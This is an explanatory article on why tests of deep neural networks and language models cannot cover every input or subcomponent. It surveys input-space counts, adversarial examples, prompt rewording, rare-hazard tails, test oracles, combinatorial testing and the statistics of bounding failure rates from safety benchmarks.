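# Why evaluations of deep neural networks cannot cover every edge case or subcomponent, and what that means for testing

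## What would it mean to test a neural network completely?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. These networks sort photographs, help to steer cars and aircraft, and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers and outside testers run sets of tests, called evaluations, to learn what a trained network can do and how it behaves. An exhaustive evaluation would run the network on every input it could receive and check every output. Nobody does this for a network of practical size. Testers instead run a finite selection of inputs and must judge how much confidence the results justify. The doubt is greatest about edge cases, which are unusual inputs or combinations of conditions that may cause a system to depart from its normal behaviour.

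### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, does very little. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero:

*u* = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, and then *v* = max(0, *u*)

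Here *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the neuron's inputs, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is the bias and *v* is the neuron's output. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. "Deep" means that there are several layers between input and output. In a classifier, the output layer has one neuron per label, and the network chooses the label whose neuron has the largest value.

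*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and biases of zero. With the survey's weights, the input (0, 1) produces totals of 1, −2 and 1 in the first hidden layer, which passes on 1, 0 and 1 because negative totals become 0. The second layer gets totals of 3, −2 and 8 and passes on 3, 0 and 8. With the input (1, 0), the first layer passes on 4, 0 and 0, and the second passes on 8, 12 and 0. The middle neuron of the second layer has gone from 0 to the largest value in the layer, and the third neuron has dropped from 8 to 0. Both inputs went through the same steps of calculation, and nobody could tell from the fifteen weights what any of the six neurons is for.

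Large networks repeat this pattern with millions or billions of weights, which no one sets by hand. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects, without anyone having programmed these features.

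A language model is a network that has gone through this process on large amounts of text. It takes in a passage and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which components called attention heads weigh which parts of the passage matter for the next step. A subcomponent is any internal part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer, an attention head or a learned feature.

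### How ordinary software gets by

Exhaustive testing was impractical long before deep learning. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ..." A faster machine that checked a billion products a second would finish Dijkstra's set in about seven months, but today's processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all of those multiplications would take the same machine roughly 10²² years.

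Software engineers have faced this problem for half a century. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which covers the basic course for testers certified by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), describes their standard methods. These start from a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to judge an output right or wrong. In an old textbook exercise, a program reads three side lengths and prints the type of triangle. The specification determines the correct word for every triple of numbers. A tester sorts the triples into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike (all sides equal, two equal, none equal, no triangle possible), and tries one triple from each.

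Testers add tests at the borders between classes, where programmers make mistakes most often. ISTQB gives the example of a condition that should read "x ≤ 10" but was typed as "x = 10". The values 10 and 11 both give the right result, but a test with 9 exposes the mistake.

Testers also divide the program into components. Unit tests check each component in isolation, integration tests check how components interact, and system tests check the whole program. Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, for instance the share of statements that ran at least once, or the share of branches taken at each "if". Full coverage does not prove that the program is correct, because a line that every test executes can still contain a division that fails only when the denominator is zero.

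None of this comes close to trying every input. Testers fill the gap by reasoning about how the program works inside. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (July 1970), Dijkstra described studying a program's structure until one is convinced that, if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Someone who reads the triangle program can see that it only compares the sides with one another, so (5, 5, 5) can stand in for (8, 8, 8), although enormous integers could still cause overflow.

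Structure also matters for a program's parts. If a program has *N* independent components, each correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability *p*ᴺ. A program with a thousand components has a 37% chance of being correct if each component has a 99.9% chance, and a 99% chance if each has a 99.999% chance. Programmers can hope for that higher level of confidence in a component because it is small, has its own specification, and can be tested alone.

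Conventional testing is an imperfect standard, though. Partition testing divides a program's inputs into classes and tests a few inputs from each. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all of its inputs or fails on all of them. One test is enough for a class only if the class is homogeneous, and knowing that it is requires something close to a proof. In the paper's statistical models, when classes mix successes and failures, a few tests per class give hardly more confidence than the same number of random tests. Hamlet and Taylor still consider partition testing indispensable for finding a fault that someone already suspects.

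### The argument in four premises

The case that networks are harder to test than this runs as follows.

1. The possible inputs are too many to run.
2. Testers cannot reliably sort the inputs into groups that the network will treat alike, so one input cannot stand for many.
3. The parts of a network have no specifications of their own, so testers cannot certify the parts one by one and then infer that the whole is sound.
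4. Confidence must therefore come from sampling inputs, from searching for failures, or from mathematical proof, and each of these has limits.

The number of possible inputs alone does little to distinguish neural networks from ordinary software, because Dijkstra's multiplier also has too many to test exhaustively. Testers of ordinary software handle this by grouping inputs and testing parts separately. The argument therefore depends on the claim that neither method is available for neural networks.

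Grouping test cases by difficulty can mislead testers, because a network that passes the hard cases may still fail easier ones. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind research post, describes agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as humans on average but never found the goal in some surprisingly simple ones. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) reports that AI drivers in simulation may cope with a complicated junction but fail at a simpler one. Engineers who test only the worst cases therefore can't assume that a system that handles those will handle anything milder.

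Networks are hard to test part by part because their logic comes from training. Pei, Wang and colleagues write in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that developers of conventional programs translate the decision logic in their heads into statements. In deep learning, training extracts that logic from data and leaves it in millions of opaque weights. Statement coverage becomes meaningless because any input runs every statement, as both inputs to the toy network did. Researchers have tried substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. But there is no specification for an individual neuron, so testers cannot write a unit test for it.

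Neural networks are also hard to repair. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) notes that when an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find the place in the code where it went wrong and correct it. Certification is also difficult under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. A claim under this standard is typically a list of items, such as cipher suites and key sizes, which the evaluator checks one by one. *SoK* (2026), which examines how such evaluations fail, finds that a machine-learning component breaks this procedure at every step. People cannot specify the component's typical failures in advance and have to discover them. It also remains an open question what a security requirement for a classifier should assert.

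The four premises also omit the problem of checking outputs. Exhaustive testing requires running every input and checking every output, and unlimited computing power would solve only the first part. Checking needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a person, a rule, a reference answer or another model. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) lists missing oracles among the field's main obstacles, because people often use these systems where the right answer is not known beforehand. Sifakis distinguishes systems whose inputs and outputs a formula can judge, such as a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed command, from language models, whose inputs and outputs are sentences. Whether a sentence is fair or appropriate depends on who is judging, so "every output is correct" has no settled meaning for a language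 model.

The remaining options are sampling, search and proof. Results from sampling apply only to inputs like those in the sample. Search can find failures much faster. DeepMind reports that its adversarial methods, which steer towards situations likely to cause failure, found failures in minutes that random testing would have needed days to find. But a search may find nothing only because it was weak. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. However, someone must be able to state the property, and the proof methods are hard to apply to large networks.

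### A weak conclusion and a strong one

This argument shows that no evaluation of a neural network is complete, because there are always untried inputs, some of which may cause failures. ISTQB teaches the same about all but trivial software. Some people also conclude that evaluations tell us little, but that does not follow, since testing lowers the probability of defects remaining undiscovered, as ISTQB points out.

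Dijkstra came close to the strong conclusion. In *Concern for Correctness* he called random sampling "hopelessly inadequate" because it covers a negligible fraction of the cases and exposes only the most obvious blunders. But he required the multiplier to be right every time, since nobody knew in advance which products it would have to compute. A sample is almost worthless as proof of a claim about all inputs.

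The failure rate is the probability that one input, drawn from a stated distribution, produces a failure. Estimating it is different because the size of the input space hardly matters, much as a pollster needs no larger sample for a larger country. Suppose a network fails on one in ten inputs from the distribution. It would get through a hundred independent random tests without a failure only about once in 38,000 attempts. A hundred such tests with no failures are therefore strong evidence that the failure rate is lower than one in ten, even if those inputs are a tiny fraction of what the network could receive.

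This shift from "always right" to "rarely wrong" also changes what a single failure means. Dijkstra mocked programmers who excused a bug as a very special case. Wiesbrock argues that one misclassified image does not show that a network is defective, and that an error in one case out of 10,000 may well be acceptable. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of product.

Testers also cannot conclude that a network has a hidden problem just because they have not examined some of its behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, states that gaps between evaluation and use create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

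The strong conclusion follows from the weak one only with further premises about the particular system and the particular claim. For example, the failures that matter may be too rare for any feasible sample to catch, the test conditions may differ from real use, or someone may deliberately look for failures. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of text-generating systems, distinguishes average performance, which a representative sample can measure, from safety, which concerns the worst case, including behaviour under attack. How far such premises hold varies greatly. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, a few thousand well-chosen test images may be enough. Sifakis puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around one failure in a hundred million hours of operation, and a few thousand tests alone would provide almost no evidence that a system meets it.

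## Why can the possible inputs not be listed or sorted into a few representative groups?

### Counting the inputs

To count the inputs that a network could receive, multiply together the number of values that each part of the input can take. Many image classifiers accept colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 whole numbers, each between 0 and 255. That gives

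256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷

possible pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 362,507 zeros. If a billion computers had each checked a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang, they would have got through about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens (a short paragraph). In a conversation, the input for each reply includes all the messages so far, so ten messages of that length make 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

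Agents, which are language models that act through software tools, also read whatever the tools return and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. As a simplified example, suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, each call has only 1,000 possible results, and the agent's memory holds some selection from 100 possible notes. There are 10⁶⁰ sequences of results and about 10³⁰ selections of notes, so a single opening request can lead to about 10⁹⁰ different situations.

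Small control networks are a partial exception. A controller with five sensor readings, each taking one of a thousand values, has 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and a machine checking a billion per second would test them all in under twelve days. But if each reading is a 32-bit number, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs.

The large number of possible inputs would not matter much if one input could represent many others, as one equilateral triangle represents nearly all other equilateral triangles in tests of the triangle program. To test a neural network this way, a tester would need to sort its inputs into groups in which one input can represent the rest.

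### Pictures that look the same

The most promising group for an image classifier is a set of pictures that a person cannot tell apart. Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, and let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, so a single photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants. If the classifier treated all these variants alike, testing one of them would be enough.

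A network that classifies one picture correctly may misclassify another that is almost identical, so testing one picture does not show how the network will treat similar ones. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny calculated changes to a picture, now called an adversarial example, could make a network misclassify it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may alter each photograph within the 8-step limit.

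Developers can reduce the problem by including adversarial examples in training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack, so an attacker can still turn about one in five of its correct answers into errors. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs is also 5.9 percentage points lower than that of the best conventional network. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the robust networks average 46.69% accuracy under attack, even with a limit of only 4 steps. The accuracies under attack may be too high, since a stronger attack could find failures that the standard one missed.

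Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why a small change to an image can change how a network classifies it. They repeatedly adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. By their measure, real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 directions, whereas the images that the standard network assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Most of these images look like noise to a person. If every class spreads through nearly the whole space of images, any photograph lies close to every class, so a small change can move it into another one. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions, although the most robust still had about 250. The explanation predicts this correlation, but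 the correlation does not establish the cause.

A network sorts pictures into groups, but a tester cannot see the boundaries between them. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, add that nobody can list all the natural pictures around which the label should stay constant, and that nobody knows the correct shape of the region around each one. Researchers use small, regular neighbourhoods around pictures because people agree that everything inside them shows the same thing.

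Someone has to calculate an adversarial change, and ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce one. When nobody is attacking the system, a network's result on one picture may therefore be a decent guide to its results on similar pictures. The evidence from language models fits this argument less well, because users routinely reword their requests without meaning any harm.

### Questions that mean the same

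In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings. They turned off random sampling so that differences in the answers came from the wording of the questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. But in the worst combinations of model and benchmark, 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting answers. An average can hide these changes because they cancel out. If rewording makes ten correct answers in a hundred wrong and nine wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only one point.

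Some of the conflicts probably come from rewordings that changed the meaning, since human checkers agreed that the questions were equivalent in only 92–98% of cases. The models are also old by now. GPT-4.1, one of the newest, came out in April 2025.

Earlier reports found larger effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 points in accuracy between equivalent prompt formats. But Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this kind of sensitivity to rigid grading. They gave the language model Gemma-2 the same science questions in 12 prompt templates. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a conventional automatic score. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

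That correction is important, but one wording still cannot represent all the others. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers, and correctness was identical across all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. On a set of very hard science questions, that share fell to 52%.

More recent evidence also suggests that rewording prompts changes average results little. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested how often models put a living subject ahead of an object, for instance when rain starts to fall on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. However, particular rewordings can still cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system that generates rewordings to expose such errors. Larger models generally make fewer errors on any one rewording,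 but still fail on some when given several. Results from one wording are therefore a much more reliable guide to a model's average accuracy than to its answer to a particular question.

### Very many hazards, each very rare

The situations a self-driving car meets are hard to group because scenes with the same elements can require different actions. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that an edge case need not contain anything unusual. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a road worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes consist of a person, a pole and a sign, but at the fixed sign the car should stop and then go when the way is clear, while at the road worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign.

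Ordinary things combine in so many ways that Koopman expects driving to have a "heavy tail", a huge number of situations that are each very unlikely but together too risky to ignore. For example, suppose two systems have the same total risk, but one has 10 fairly common hazards and the other has 100,000 rare ones. Each test is a random situation from real use in which at most one hazard can arise, and the system fails whenever one does.

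| | 10 common hazards | 100,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each hazard per test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Total failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failures expected in 10,000 tests | 100 | 100 |
| Different hazards that appear | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Failure rate after fixing every hazard seen | almost certainly 0 | about 0.999% |
| Tests needed to find hazards carrying half the risk | about 700 | about 7 million |

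A common hazard has only a 0.005% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests, while a rare one has only a 0.1% chance of appearing at all. Both systems fail about a hundred times, so the tests measure their failure rates equally well. In the first system, engineers can remove the risk by fixing ten problems, each of which causes about ten of the failures. In the second, almost every failure has a different cause, so even a hundred successful repairs barely change the failure rate.

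In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman made the same calculation for cars that meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same testing will reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those will reduce the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

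One repair may remove several hazards, whereas the argument so far assumes that each repair removes only one. Koopman's team once found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Better data on yellow clothing might improve detection of people in both raincoats and work vests. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a "case" can mean anything from a whole driving situation to a change in a small patch of an image. The number of hazards therefore depends partly on how someone describes them. Some rare cases are also not difficult for the network, even if they never appeared in development.

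A repair may not even remove the hazard that prompted it. Koopman cites a 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. How heavy the tail of rare failures is must be measured for each system, and in his 2018 talk Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument that inputs cannot be listed or grouped is strongest where failures keep coming, almost none of them repeats, and repairs do not carry over to similar cases.

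### Someone has to judge the answers

Even if a computer could run all 10⁵⁰⁰ short prompts, testers would still need a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether each answer is correct. Software engineers call the lack of one the oracle problem, and it makes testing difficult even with far fewer prompts. A person who takes one minute per answer needs about 167 hours to judge 10,000 answers and nearly nine working years to judge a million.

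Automatic graders are faster, but their mistakes can outnumber rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one input in 1,000 and the grader wrongly rejects 1% of good answers. In 10,000 tests there will be about 10 real failures and about 100 false alarms, so a tester who relied on the grader would report about 11 times the true failure rate. Wrongly accepting bad answers is worse for safety, because if a grader consistently accepts a certain kind of bad answer, adding more tests will not expose it. The 25%-to-90% range that Hua and colleagues found for Gemma-2 was largely an oracle problem of this sort, since the automatic score did not reliably identify correct answers.

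Metamorphic testing is a common way around the problem. It checks a relation between outputs instead of judging each output alone. For example, a slightly altered photograph should keep its label, and a reworded question should get an equivalent answer. The tester doesn't need a reference answer and can generate as many variants as the budget allows. But a model that gives the same wrong answer for every variant will pass. Wiesbrock adds that the extra test cases don't account for the statistical nature of these systems.

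Metamorphic testing also requires a clear rule about what should stay the same when an input changes. Researchers studying image classifiers had one, since an invisible change to an image should not change its label. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that these models have no single well-defined task, which makes failures harder to define and measure.

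### Realistic inputs and combinations of conditions

A defender of conventional methods can reply that most of this count is irrelevant because testers need to cover only the pictures that cameras produce. Nearly all of the 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures are meaningless static, and cameras produce only a tiny, highly structured subset.

The pictures that a camera could take are only a subset of all possible pictures, but there are still far too many to list. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative minimum for their number at 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. By the measure of Salvatore and colleagues, natural photographs of one ImageNet class vary in only about 20 directions. Even if someone could identify those directions, testing every combination of ten settings along each would take 10²⁰ pictures per class.

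Structure in the inputs is more useful for sampling them than for listing them. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of the images that a diagnostic network will be given there, without anyone having to describe the set of all possible X-rays. Using the sample to represent other hospitals requires the further assumption that their X-rays are similar.

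Combinatorial testing exploits structure more systematically. The tester lists the factors that might matter, such as blur, darkness and rain, and picks a small set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination for every pair of conditions. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures need only a few factors to coincide. Those eight tests could easily miss a failure that requires five particular conditions together.

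*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions about pictures can handle changes to the picture or the question separately but fail when the two are combined. The study degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 altered pictures and 20 altered questions per original, and 400 combinations of the two. The study then selected the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. Two Qwen models failed at least one combination for 26% to 29% of these questions, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when either the picture was blurred or the question had garbled letters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

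A covering array here needs 25 tests per question to include every pair of factor values. For the Qwen models, such arrays found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing 25 random combinations found about 43%, and starting with the most severe combinations found 65–68%. The best method tried the combinations on which other models had failed most often, and found about 80%. Covering every pair missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions because the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors.

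About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, and a manual review confirmed 57 of 71 doubtful ones, so neither chance nor bad grading explains these results. However, the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may have fewer such gaps.

Even a better covering array would guarantee coverage only of the tester's descriptions, and would show little about the inputs that fit them. "Slight blur with a typing error" describes a vast number of inputs, and one test can represent them all only if they form a homogeneous class in Hamlet and Taylor's sense. Some researchers try to get better descriptions from the data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method in which a second network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and the tester covers combinations of ranges of those numbers. But the network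 being tested may still respond differently to pictures within the same combination.

Combinatorial testing works best when a few known factors cause the failures and each has a short list of settings, as with the configuration of the software around a network. It is also a sensible way to look for faults in the network itself, but it does not give a failure rate, because a covering array does not reflect how often each combination occurs. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. With the German ratio of about three dogs to four cats, its accuracy is 90.7%.

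Wiesbrock therefore assigns a probability to each class of operating conditions and draws test cases from each class in proportion to its probability. The classes can then be less uniform than conventional testing requires. A tester who wants only the overall failure rate can use a class that mixes successes and failures, provided that the tests within it are selected at random and the class is weighted correctly.

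## How many passed tests support a claim that failures are rare?

To measure a system's overall failure rate, testers draw inputs at random from the deployment distribution, which is the set of inputs the system receives in real use, weighted by how often each occurs. Testers need more draws to support a claim that failures are rarer.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on a random input with probability *p*, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability

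(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests in an evaluation, since 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.59.

To get an upper limit on the failure rate, the tester works out which rates would have made a clean result unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

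*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

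For a language model that passes 520 tests, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 uses. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 5,700 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the tests do not show that it is.

False certification occurs when a system passes every test even though its true failure rate is above the acceptable level. The table gives the probability of false certification for three evaluation sizes, and the number of tests needed to keep that probability below 5%.

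| True failure rate | Clean result on 520 tests | On 2,100 tests | On 100,000 tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | almost 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.005% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 90.5% | about 3 million |

Supporting a claim of a tenfold lower failure rate requires about ten times as many tests. The calculation still works if a test fails. With exactly one failure in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which for 520 tests is 0.9%.

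### How much a clean result should change a belief

The 95% in the rule of three is not the probability that the system is safe. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should move such a belief. The method compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable failure rate *p* and an acceptable rate of half that. Dividing the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second gives the likelihood ratio:

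[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

The tester multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable failure rate by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the test result provides almost no evidence.

Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the model passes 520 tests. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the probability that the model fails at that rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability drops only to about 44%. If the unacceptable rate is one in 100,000, it drops only to 49.9%.

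The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 tests without a failure if the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

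Kaur also derives a threshold for the unacceptable failure rate, below which this kind of evaluation is uninformative because a developer can't run enough tests. In the main example, a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, and a result counts as informative if it at least halves the odds of the unacceptable rate. If that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even passing all 100,000 tests would not do this. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

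The boundary depends on the assumed number of tests. For a developer who can run ten million independent tests, it moves to about 1.4 in ten million. The choice of hypotheses matters less, as long as their failure rates are far apart. Comparing *p* with zero instead of half of *p* only halves the required number of tests. Telling apart two rates that differ by a tenth would take far more tests.

### Clean results and single failures

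Kaur shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure when failures are fairly common. With 520 tests, the two results carry equal weight at an unacceptable failure rate of about 0.13%, and the clean result is the stronger evidence above that rate.

This finding is easy to misread because one failure does not always count against the model. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 tests from an unacceptable model and between two and three from an acceptable one. A single failure therefore favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 6.8, and no failures favours it by a factor of 13.7. A clean result favours the acceptable rate more strongly than a single failure favours the unacceptable rate only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, a clean result favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 1.7,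 and a single failure favours the unacceptable rate by a factor of 1.2.

Kaur distinguishes how often a model fails, which this section has discussed so far, from whether it can fail in a certain way at all. A single failure is much better evidence about the second question than the first. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon and can repeat the result, the model has that ability, however many other prompts it refused. A repeatable finding from a procedure with a 1% false alarm rate multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100, whereas a clean result on ordinary prompts barely changes them.

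### The sizes of real test suites

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used collections of test prompts. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would require more than 140 times as many prompts as the largest collection has.

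The audit used only assumed failure rates and the number of prompts in each suite. It did not compare the quality of the suites, which do not all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The comparison is still useful because developers cite all of these suites as evidence that a model is fit for release.

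Comparing two models takes more tests than putting a limit on the failure rate of one, so a suite large enough to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts can be too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor. If a developer halves a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In Kaur's simulations, a suite the size of AdvBench detected it only 23% of the time.

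### Prompts that come in families

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. But test authors often write one harmful request and produce many versions of it from a template. If a model handles the first version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so each additional version provides less new information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate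 and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same difficulty. Kaur's example is the 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and found a response worse than a standard refusal for four of them. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had led to a failure. Users receive individual answers, and these figures don't give the failure rate per answer. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers failed, so the five answers to a prompt were clearly not independent tests.

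### When the requirement is one in a billion

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

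These figures are the expected wait for a single failure. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate requires about three times as long without a failure, which is 342 years with 10,000 copies.

The requirement is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate for a similar aviation standard, which allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the computer is only one of many critical systems on board.

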